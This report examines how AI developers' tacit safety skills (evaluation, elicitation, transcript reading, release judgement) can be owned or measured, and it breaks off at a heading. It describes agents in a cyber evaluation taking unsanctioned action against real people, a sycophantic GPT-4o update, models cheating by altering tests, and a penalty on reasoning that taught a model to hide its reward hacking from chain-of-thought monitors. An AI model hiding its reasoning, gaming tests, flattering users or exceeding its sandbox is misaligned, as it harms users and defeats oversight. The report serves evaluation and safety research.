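# Tacit Safety Know-How at AI Developers: What Can Be Owned, Measured and Preserved

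## What is the difference between know-how a company can own and know-how it cannot?

Know-how is practical knowledge of how to get a result. A company keeps some of it in manuals, code and databases, and usually much more in the habits and judgement of its staff. Lawyers, accountants and management scholars have long disagreed about how much of this the company owns. The question matters for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, because much of what keeps those models safe is skill. Staff need it to test a model for dangerous abilities, notice when something goes wrong during development, and judge whether the model is fit to release. A developer that owned this skill outright could protect it and pass it on. Otherwise, the developer may lose it when staff leave, and might not notice for a while.

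This report uses several AI terms. A model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights by repeatedly adjusting them using large amounts of data. In reinforcement learning, a kind of training, a scoring system grades the model's attempts, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model, for instance by trying to talk it into giving dangerous instructions, to find its weak points before others do. A system card is a document a developer publishes alongside a model to describe its abilities, its risks and the tests it went through. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous abilities it will look for and what it will do if it finds them.

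### The distinction and its four claims

Intangible property is property with no physical substance, such as a patent, a debt or a brand. A popular online encyclopedia's entry divides it into legal and competitive intangible property. The legal kind covers patents, copyrights, trademarks and the like. The competitive kind is the source from which people create the legal kind, and consists of knowledge in its original form, collaboration and engagement with a process. According to the entry, competitive intangible property "cannot be owned, extinguished, or transferred", and its sources end up "escaping quantification".

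According to the entry, nobody can own, extinguish (end), transfer or measure a competitive intangible. These are four separate claims, but the entry presents them as if they must all be true or all be false, and it cites no source for any of them.

Both labels were in use by 2011. A blog post, *intangible assets* (2011), puts trade secrets, copyrights, patents and trademarks on the legal side and know-how, which it describes as "legally non-ownable", on the competitive side. It names no source either, and it reads so much like a reference entry that it may well be a copy of one, so it is weak evidence of who had the idea first.

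The most likely candidate is Ken Standfield, an Australian writer on management. His *Intangible Finance Standards* (2005) proposed a system for valuing and reporting intangibles. The publisher advertised the book as separating what the law already requires of firms from what it doesn't require but would give them a competitive edge. That contrast is suggestive, but it concerns what firms must do and doesn't address ownership. The book's table of contents contrasts "hard" with "soft" intangibles and lists "ownership based" among the problems with existing valuations. None of its headings uses either of the encyclopedia's labels.

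Standfield's earlier book, *Intangible Management* (2002), comes closer in spirit. Standfield argues that you can possess a chair, but each person's perception of the chair is their own, and anyone who tried to own a perception would struggle to pass it on exactly, enforce the claim against others or prove damages. Standfield also sorts a company's resources into three levels, the first being legal property rights, and complains that conventional management deals with only 6 of the 18 types of resource a company has.

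Standfield, though, held the opposite view on measurement. *Intangible Management* attributes the belief that intangibles are unquantifiable to "conventional theory", and the abstract of the 2005 book promises reproducible methods for valuing them. The encyclopedia's account could plausibly descend from Standfield, but nobody has shown that it does. If it does, somebody reversed one of its four claims along the way.

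### Having and doing

A better documented version of the distinction is about a decade older. Richard Hall's doctoral thesis at Newcastle University (Hall, 1992) argued that a company's lasting advantage over its rivals comes from differences in four kinds of capability. Regulatory and positional capabilities rest on assets, which are things the company has, such as a patent or a reputation. Functional and cultural capabilities rest on competencies, which are things the company does, such as responding quickly to customers or coping as a whole organisation with change. A journal article from the same year, *The strategic analysis of intangible resources* (Hall, 1992), described intangible resources as the "feedstock" of these differences. *A framework linking intangible resources and capabilities to sustainable competitive advantage* (Hall, 1993) then tried out the scheme in six case studies.

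The thesis also reports a national postal survey in which chief executives rated reputation, employee know-how and organisational culture as the intangible resources that contributed most to business success. None of the three can be registered at a patent office. The survey measured what executives believe, which may differ from what makes companies succeed.

Hall distinguishes what a company has from what it does, while the encyclopedia distinguishes what a company can own from what it can't. The two distinctions mostly sort things the same way, but reputation is hard to place. Hall counts it as an asset, although a company doesn't own what other people think of it. The law gives the company some control over the name its reputation is attached to, but little more. Skill is easier to classify under both distinctions, because it is something a company's staff do and something the company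 can't own.

### What an owner can do with a patent

A patent is a right to stop other people from making, using or selling an invention, typically for 20 years from the date of application. Its owner can license it, which means letting somebody else use the invention while keeping the right, or assign it, which means signing the right over to a buyer. The owner can also end the right, which lawyers call extinguishment. In the United States, a patent holder can do this by dedicating the rest of the term to the public or by not paying the maintenance fees. In Britain, the holder can offer to surrender the patent to the patent office.

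An engineer's skill at finding faults cannot be signed over or surrendered. When a pump keeps tripping and three colleagues have found nothing in the logs, a skilled engineer may ask who replaced a valve last month and go straight to the fault. The engineer can teach a colleague to do something similar over months, but signing a document cannot give the colleague the skill and remove it from the engineer. The engineer can promise never to use the skill again, and a court may or may not enforce that promise, but the engineer will still have the skill.

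The claim that a patent can be extinguished but an engineer's skill cannot adds little to the claim that only the patent can be owned. A patent is a right over an invention. When its owner surrenders it, the right ends, but the knowledge remains in the published specification and in the minds of those who have read it. An engineer's eye for faults is itself knowledge, and it comes with no right that anyone could surrender.

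The encyclopedia entry distinguishes intellectual property by voluntary extinguishment, or whether the owner can choose to give it up. It finds that competitive intangibles fail this test and concludes that they therefore can't be quantified. Intellectual property law has no standard test by that name. The conclusion also doesn't follow, because some things that people can't give up, such as their height, are easy to measure. Whether know-how can be measured is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

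### Is it property at all?

The obvious objection to "competitive intangible property" is that something nobody can own isn't property. In the traditional theory of property law, property differs from other legal relationships because its holder can transfer it to a third party. That's why a debt counts as property although nobody can touch it. The encyclopedia entry also contradicts itself. It opens by defining intangible property as something a person or corporation can own and transfer, but a few sentences later it introduces a form that nobody can own or transfer.

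Universities often list know-how among the intellectual property they claim from their researchers. *Intangible Assets and Intellectual Property*, a guide from the American Association of University Professors, treats such claims as absurd because there is no theory of ownership for know-how. The guide instead distinguishes between owning an intangible asset, possessing it, and merely having access to it. A researcher whose photograph appears on the cover of a major journal may own the copyright in the photograph, but doesn't own the resulting fame. By the same reasoning, an AI developer has access to a tester's skill for as long as the tester works there and is willing to use it.

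This report shortens the encyclopedia's term to "competitive intangible", without the word "property", to mean a source of advantage that nobody owns as such. A term for these is still useful because companies plainly profit from them and would miss them. The shortened term leaves open how far the law can protect them indirectly. Trade secret law protects some of them, since it covers valuable information that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret.

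### Knowing more than one can tell

Skill is hard to own in large part because intellectual property law requires something identifiable to protect. Copyright covers a work that its author has fixed in some medium, a patent application has to describe the invention in writing, and a trademark is a sign. Much skill has never been put into any such form, and philosophers have argued that some of it couldn't be.

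The modern argument starts with the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who separated knowing *how* from knowing *that* in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle argued that people must be able to act intelligently without first consulting a rule in their heads. Consulting a rule is itself something you can do well or badly, since you can pick the wrong rule or apply the right one stupidly. If doing it well required consulting a further rule, that would require another, and nobody would ever act. A boy can learn chess by watching other people play, and come to make only legal moves, without being able to state the rules.

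Not everyone accepts that skill differs from knowledge of facts. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowing How* (2001) that a person who knows how to ride a bicycle knows a fact, namely that a certain way of moving is a way to ride one. But their account also requires the rider to grasp this fact in a special, practical way. That requirement matters for ownership because, even if skill is knowledge of facts, a company can't put the practical way of grasping them in a memo.

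Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, gave the subject its usual name. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) Polanyi began from the observation that people "can know more than we can tell". You can pick out a friend's face from a crowd of thousands and be unable to say how you did it. Polanyi's explanation was that in any skilled act you attend *from* a set of particulars *to* the thing they add up to: from the features to the face, from the pressure of the handle in your palm to the nail. You rely on the particulars without looking at them, which is why you can't list them afterwards. One of Polanyi's exhibits was an experiment that Richard Lazarus and Robert McCleary published in 1949. They showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to react to the shock syllables in advance, though when asked they could not say which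 syllables those were. (Later psychologists disputed how much awareness the subjects really lacked.)

An earlier book of Polanyi's, *Personal Knowledge* (1958), has the example that everybody remembers. A cyclist who starts to topple steers into the fall, and the physics of this is simple. At speed *v*, leaning at an angle *θ*, the rider stays up by following a curve of radius

*r* = *v*² / (*g* tan *θ*),

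where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At half the speed, the same lean calls for a curve four times as tight. Cyclists obey this formula all day, and hardly any of them know it. Learning it would not help them stay on. So here is a case in which somebody *has* written the knowledge down, completely and correctly, and the text still can't do the job of the skill.

Polanyi thought that people could communicate some tacit knowledge if they had the right tool. *The Tacit Dimension* describes how the police had recently begun helping witnesses communicate what they knew of a face by letting them choose from a large collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features. The witnesses still couldn't describe the face from scratch, but the pictures let them convey much of what they knew.

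The sociologist Harry Collins, who had spent years studying how laser builders and other scientists learn from one another, thought the word "tacit" covered too much. His *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge.

- *Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but haven't. Perhaps they want to hide it, or they don't realise that the listener lacks it, or they don't know that they're doing anything special.
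- *Somatic* tacit knowledge is in the body and brain, like balance on a bicycle. Collins thought that science could in principle describe it in full, and that engineers could build machines to do the same thing. The description would still be useless to a learner, because human bodies don't work by following it.
- *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a group. Riding in traffic is the contrasting example to balance: how far to trust a driver's glance depends on the city, the conventions keep changing, and the only way to keep up is to live among people who share them.

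The three kinds of tacit knowledge differ in how far a company can own them. A company can turn relational knowledge into a document by asking the right person the right question, and then it owns the document. Somatic knowledge stays with the individual. An individual has collective knowledge only as a member of the group, so a rival who hires one person away may get less than it paid for. A safety team's shared sense of what counts as a worrying result could be collective knowledge. It could also be relational knowledge that nobody has written up yet, and it's hard to tell which from the outside.

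William van Caenegem, a law professor at Bond University in Australia, observed in *Intellectual Property and Intellectual Capital* (2002) that tacit knowledge sits in employees' minds, so it moves when they move and is mostly beyond the reach of intellectual property law. Labour law governs it instead, through the rules on when people may quit, whom they may join and whether they may set up in competition. The firm usually owns what remains "when all employees go home", such as databases, manuals and training materials. But van Caenegem adds that intellectual property rights do not cover everything firms write down, and that written knowledge is generally no use without somebody who understands it, so it rarely trades well on its own.

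### Tacit is not the same as secret

Whether knowledge is tacit and whether it is secret are better treated as separate questions. The first is whether anyone has put it into words, and the second is whether its holder keeps it from outsiders. People often use both terms loosely for whatever a company knows and outsiders don't. Collins's scheme encourages this a little, since it counts deliberately concealed knowledge as "relational" tacit knowledge. That helps explain why a newcomer can't get hold of something, but it confuses the question of who owns it, because a secret formula in a safe is about as ownable as knowledge gets. The examples below are illustrations from AI safety work.

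| | Kept from outsiders | Open to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| **Codified** | An unpublished file of prompts that get past a model's safeguards | A published safety framework |
| **Tacit** | A red team's feel for where its company's unreleased model is likely to give way | The knack, common among testers at many organisations, of telling from a log whether the model failed or the test broke |

The file of prompts is easy to own. A developer can lock it up, license it or delete it, though a thief can copy it in seconds. The published framework is just as easy to copy, but this doesn't harm the developer, which wanted people to read it. The red team's feel for the unreleased model is harder to classify. A confidentiality agreement can stop the team from talking about it but doesn't give the developer a copy, and the team couldn't have fully explained it anyway. Testers will happily show one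 another how they read logs, but the skill remains scarce because it takes practice to acquire, and a company that wants to own it has nothing to lock up.

Publishing know-how and writing it down therefore solve different problems. Publishing every document a developer has would still not give outsiders its testers' skill, and having the testers write down all they can would not help outsiders if the developer kept the result private.

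### Four questions

The encyclopedia's four claims become questions when applied to the people who test, train and release AI models, and each is ambiguous.

1. Can a developer own its safety staff's know-how? It may have no title to the skill itself and still own the documents, the secrets and the contractual promises that surround it.
2. Can anyone extinguish it? Nobody can surrender a skill by signing a form. A skill can also die out because the people who had it left or stopped practising, and the claim that competitive intangibles cannot be extinguished is silent on whether that happens.
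3. Can anyone transfer it? No deed will do it. Teaching might, or hiring, or a year of working side by side, and then the question is how much arrives.
4. Does it escape quantification? Somebody can always produce a number, whether a price or a headcount. What needs settling is whether the number rises and falls with how well the staff can do the work.

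## What do AI safety evaluators know that their written procedures leave out?

Whether any number can track a safety team's skill depends on what that skill consists of, and testing models for danger is a good place to look for it. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help somebody do severe harm, for example by breaking into a company's network or working out how to make a biological weapon. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compares the twelve safety frameworks that AI companies had published by December 2025. Nine of them set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards, so test results can affect which safeguards a model needs. Seven include a commitment to elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test, but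 staff still have to work out how to do this.

In most current evaluations, the model works as an agent. It gets a task, a spending limit and a computer with some tools, and works in steps until it finishes or reaches the limit.

### Choosing the tasks

Nobody can directly test whether a model would help a terrorist, so evaluators use proxy tasks. A protocol can list these tasks, but someone has to choose them, and the choice affects the result.

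METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is an example. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its staff estimate how long each task takes a human expert and then fit a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. In its simplest form the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the human time, *β* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. On METR's original tasks, the horizon of the best models had doubled every 109 days since 2024. METR revised the tasks in January 2026 and the figure fell to 89 days. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts this down to the new tasks probably having a slightly different spread of difficulty, which happens when you update a pool of tasks "without having a rigid selection criteria". METR thought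 the new set was better overall. That was a judgement, and no written rule produced it.

METR also had AI models design evaluations. In November 2026 it reported that its researchers had scored these designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Current models have presumably absorbed most of what people have published about evaluations, so you'd expect at least a few usable designs if the published writing were enough. But the models may be weak at open-ended work of any kind. Or METR's researchers may have scored the designs against an unwritten in-house standard. That standard would be relational tacit knowledge in Collins's sense, and METR could write it down.

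### Building somewhere to work

The agent needs an environment and tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a network of government AI safety institutes built these for tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes adapted some tasks from chatbot tests by turning requests for advice into orders, so that "how can I do this" became "do this for me". They used imitation tools that simulated actions without carrying them out. In some of the original tests, a language model simulated the tools, but its output varied from run to run, so the institutes replaced it with handwritten tools. They also translated the tools into eight languages, which took some discussion about which parts of the code to translate.

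Those decisions are now in print for the next team to copy, but it will still meet problems of its own, some of them hard to see. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that machine configuration alone could shift scores on coding tests by more than the few percentage points that often separate the top models. An environment can also fail to contain the agent. In 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. A protocol can specify the memory, time limits and network rules, but evaluators need experience to suspect these settings when a score looks odd.

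### Elicitation

Evaluators draw out a model's abilities through prompts, tools, further training and the size of the budget they give it. They usually count the budget in tokens, the chunks of text (often shorter than a word) that a model reads and writes.

The best recent measurements of how the token budget affects results come from UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026. It compared results on cyber tasks under limits ranging from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. For the best models, the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task at which a model succeeds four times in five, rose from roughly 2 hours at the lower limit to 14 hours at the higher one. Models solved around 8% of the tasks only once the budget reached 10 million tokens. One test, a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model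 completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

The token budget also changed how fast AI seemed to be improving. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. A developer that kept its old budget would therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last.

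In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They used deliberately simple techniques: larger compute budgets, automatic summaries of earlier work when the model's working memory filled up, and repeated chances to submit an answer. Depending on the condition, the model was told either whether each answer was right or only that it had been received. Repeated submission helped on all the main benchmarks, but the other effects varied by task. Larger budgets helped a good deal in cybersecurity and mathematics but very little on a set of medical conversations. Splitting the budget among several short attempts worked best on plain questions and answers and worst on tasks where the agent had to maintain a working environment.

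These results show that the set-up can change a score a lot, but they are weaker evidence that the set-up takes *tacit* skill. "Allow 50 million tokens" is a written instruction that a newcomer can follow on the first day. Much of the measured difference comes from not knowing something that fits in a sentence. Knowing which technique will suit an unfamiliar task, or when another week of trying would be wasted, seems harder to convey. Neither study measured that skill directly, which would require giving experienced and inexperienced teams the same model, tasks and budget and comparing their scores.

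### Reading transcripts and grading

Each run leaves a transcript, a log of what the agent wrote and did. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports on 6,390 of them. In this type of testing, a single transcript can fill dozens of pages. The researchers looked for refusals, faults in how the agent used its tools, and distinctive ways models fail. These can all look the same in a table of scores. For example, a model gets zero whether it refuses to attack a server or doesn't know how.

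Reading transcripts can also lower a score, by revealing cheating. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped it conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and also found many cases of cheating. A protocol can require staff to read a sample of transcripts and can list the known faults, but someone still has to recognise a fault that isn't on the list.

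Grading is easy when a program can do it, for instance by checking whether the agent found a hidden string of text. Otherwise evaluators need rules, and those of Seah and colleagues were fairly thorough. An agent failed if it carried out a harmful task, even partly, and it also failed if it refused a harmless one. Two AI models and human annotators graded the runs, and the institutes calculated a discrepancy rate:

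discrepancy rate = tasks on which human and AI judge disagree / tasks that the human could grade.

The agreement rate excludes runs that the annotators marked "not applicable", often because the case was hard even for a person to assess, so it measures agreement on the easier cases. The AI judges had no instruction to use that category. The annotators could also look at the AI judges' verdicts while forming their own, which may have increased agreement.

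### What a low score means

A safety threshold concerns what a model could do for somebody determined to get the most out of it. If *s*(*p*) is the model's score under set-up *p*, the evaluator wants to know the largest value of *s*(*p*) over all the set-ups that a capable attacker could use. A single test gives one value of *s*(*p*), which is a lower bound on that maximum as long as the successes are genuine. If this lower bound is above the threshold, the model has crossed it. If it's below, the model may lack the ability or the test may have been poor, and the evaluator can't tell which from the score alone.

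Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. A developer has 100 hacking tasks and a rule that a model solving 40% of them needs stronger safeguards before release. A newcomer runs the test and the model scores 20%. An expert reads the transcripts of the 80 failures, changes the set-up and runs it again. This time the model scores 45%, and the verdict reverses. The extra 25 tasks break down like this:

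| Why the first run failed (illustrative) | Tasks recovered | Would good standard software have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| The token budget ran out | 10 | Yes |
| The grader rejected right answers in an unexpected format | 3 | Yes |
| A missing program made the task impossible | 5 | No |
| The model dropped a promising approach after one error, and a different prompt kept it going | 7 | No |

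The newcomer would not have discovered the problem by calculating the usual statistics. With 100 tasks, the 95% margin of error around a score of 20% is about 8 percentage points, so the newcomer could report a range of 12% to 28% and conclude that the model was safely under the threshold. That range accounts for chance in the selection of tasks but not for a bad set-up. The expert's range is about 35% to 55%, so the expert is less sure that the model is over the threshold than the newcomer was that it was under, but is much closer to the truth.

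### Testing somebody else's model

Experience with one company's models might not carry over to another's. In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models, and in August they published the results together. According to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*, OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The companies used simulated scenarios to look for misuse, flattery of the user, sabotage and attempts at self-preservation. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned. Of OpenAI's models, o3 behaved most robustly, and the other three more often helped with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

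Both companies described their work cautiously. OpenAI said it had looked for "model propensities", the kinds of bad behaviour a model might show, and had not attempted full-scale threat modelling. Anthropic's team called the science of alignment evaluations "new and far from mature".

Testing for propensities arguably takes more familiarity with a model than testing for ability. In an ability test, it is fair to push the model as hard as possible, since a real success proves the ability however the tester got it. In a propensity test, a tester who pushes too hard may produce the behaviour that the test then reports. Somebody who has watched the model for months has a better chance of distinguishing its own tendencies from behaviour the test induced. The exercise couldn't show how much unfamiliarity hampered either company, because that would have required both to run the same tests on the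 same model and compare the results.

When METR evaluated GPT-5, OpenAI filled in an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. So even experienced outsiders needed help from the people who had built the model, which is one argument for embedded assessors, outside evaluators with nearly an employee's access. But at least some of what METR lacked was ordinary information that OpenAI could write down once METR knew what to ask.

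Government institutes have gone furthest in studying evaluation methods for their own sake. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) as a proof of concept. The second, described in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. By the third, the participants said outright that they were more interested in understanding the problems of testing agents than in the models' results.

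The second exercise had taught them to pay attention to details they might once have left to habit. They used two AI judges instead of one, and translated the instructions to the agents and judges as well as the tasks, to see whether that changed the outcome. In the cybersecurity half of the third exercise, which UK AISI led, they separately analysed variations in prompt wording and bugs in the virtual machines, which are among the smallest differences there can be between two testing teams.

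In the half on fraud and leaks, Singapore ran the main tests itself, with one piece of software, and gave the other countries guides for annotating the results. That kept the runs comparable, but it left untested how much nine teams' results would differ if each team worked alone from the same written protocol. That would have been the most useful finding for judging how much a protocol leaves out.

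### Do standard tools remove the gap?

A sceptic could reply that most of this will pass as the field matures. Evaluators can now download shared software such as Inspect, a toolkit from UK AISI, and good default settings will do what an expert used to do by hand.

Considerable evidence supports the reply. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple set-up, built in Inspect, for all five of their main benchmarks and still got large gains without clever tailoring. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. UK AISI also keeps turning judgement into procedure. It has published a structured protocol for elicitation experiments, a statistical framework for checking AI judges, and a tool for deciding when to stop a test. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether a model's results have stopped rising.

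McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on what simple methods can elicit, and warn that a shared framework makes results comparable but does not guarantee full elicitation. If every team uses the same mediocre set-up, their results will agree but will all underestimate what the model can do.

Default settings also go out of date. Until late 2025, a low budget limit was reasonable for cyber tests, because models got stuck early and extra budget rarely changed the results. Then UK AISI, working with the company Irregular, found that recent models could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. The old limit had become too low, and it took people who doubted it to find that out.

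In the invented example above, good standard software would have recovered 13 of the 25 missing tasks, which raises the score to 33% but leaves it below the threshold. Standard tools probably remove most of the difference between a newcomer and an expert on familiar kinds of task with last year's models. But a safety decision is usually about a new model, and the remaining difference can change the verdict.

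### Why newer models are harder to measure

A growing share of evaluators' work seems to rest on judgement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In the rest of the post's title, they describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

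One difficulty is that evaluators run out of hard tasks. In March 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 had solved most of METR's previous task set, METR put the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), partly because the set had few very long tasks and the time humans would need for those was more often guessed than measured.

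With so little data at the top end, results depend more on choices in the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an outside reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), found that counting humans' failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed much less, by under 10% in every variation. That is reassuring for forecasts of progress but helps less with applying a threshold, which requires the developer to know how capable a particular model is.

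Harder tasks are also expensive to calibrate. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a 27-hour horizon will grow to roughly 270 hours in a year, or nearly seven working weeks. Two human attempts at each of 50 tasks of that length would take 27,000 hours, so evaluators will have to estimate more of the human completion times instead of measuring them.

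Some of the most important work has no answer key. One example is scoring philosophical arguments, which models did less well than people in METR's November tests. Choosing a promising research direction raises the same problem, since it can take months to find out whether the choice was good. Evaluators can't yet automate the grading of such work, so the score depends on finding people with good judgment.

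## What judgement goes into training and releasing a model safely?

Like graders, the staff who train and release a model make judgements that affect safety. During training, they decide what to reward and what to leave alone. Before a release, they may have to decide whether to trust good test results or a colleague's feeling that something is wrong. Developers seldom publish how they made such decisions, and usually do so because one went badly.

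### An update that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update came to be released.

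OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, which are separate scores for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and popularity with users. Staff choose the signals and decide how much each one counts. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. It also changed how the model handled memory and recent data. Each change had looked good when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

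Some invented numbers show how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs make up a share *w* of the total reward, the candid answer leads by

0.2(1 − *w*) − 0.4*w* = 0.2 − 0.6*w*,

so training favours candour until *w* reaches one third. Two changes that each shift a fifth of the weight towards pleasing the user would both pass a test alone. Together they bring *w* to 0.4, and training starts to favour flattery.

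OpenAI then reviewed the update. Its offline evaluations, sets of test questions that staff run before release, generally looked good. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users who had the old one. The trial users seemed to like it. Finally, experienced staff spent a lot of time talking to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks".

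Some of those testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back an update with good results, and it launched the update because the trial users had responded well. By Sunday 27 April the problem was obvious. That night staff changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

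OpenAI later said the launch was "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, thinks the company's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and user trials over the vibe checks.

The testers' complaint resembles Polanyi's examples, since they noticed something in the model's manner that they couldn't name. But OpenAI didn't need special intuition to know that sycophancy was bad. Its Model Spec, the published document on how its models should behave, already discouraged it. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The testers' intuition mattered because OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. A decent test might well have caught the problem without them, and OpenAI began adding one after the rollback.

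The company also committed to treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It planned an optional early trial for interested users and promised to announce even subtle updates. It didn't say how strong testers' unease must be to stop a launch, so someone still has to judge that each time.

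### A penalty that hid what it punished

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is called a chain of thought, or CoT, and developers read it, usually with the help of another AI model, for signs of misbehaviour. One form of misbehaviour is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a coding model might alter the tests its program is supposed to pass, and its reasoning will often include the plan.

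Long's *Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique* quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's advice never to take the obvious step of penalising a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut. Mowshowitz's rule is to train only on the final output, because training on the reasoning, or on any technique used to inspect it, will teach the model to defeat the inspection.

A simple model shows why. In it, an honest attempt earns an average reward of *H*, and a successful shortcut earns a larger reward, *R*. Any reasoning that mentions the shortcut incurs a penalty, *C*.

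| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Works honestly | *H* |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | *R* − *C* |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | *R* |

A large enough *C* makes open cheating score lower than honest work, but silent cheating still scores highest however large *C* is. Training can produce silent cheating without the model planning any deception. Some attempts happen to leave out the sentence that reveals the cheating, those attempts score higher, and training makes them more common. The penalty works as intended only if the model can't carry out the shortcut without writing it down, which is more likely for a long, complicated scheme than for a quick edit to a test file.

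Google found a case of this in its own training, where a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. It disclosed the case in October 2026 alongside its Gemini 4 Argon model, whose safety work Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The model's safety report, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives measurements from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from about 11.2% to about 36.4%.

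If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while the number that the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who tracked the problem by counting suspicious words would have concluded that it had shrunk by more than half.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader couldn't see the model's reasoning. The model kept mentioning its hacks at roughly the same rate, which is good evidence that the penalty was what made it stop mentioning them in the other run. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise, since models often learn more shortcuts as training goes on, even without a penalty.

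Following Mowshowitz's rule exactly may not be enough, either. In the toy experiments of *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised a model only for mentioning a form of cheating in its final output, and the model stopped mentioning it in its reasoning too. So a developer that never grades the reasoning still has to think about which penalties on the answers might also change the reasoning, and the rule doesn't help with that.

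### Why a known rule did not prevent the accidents

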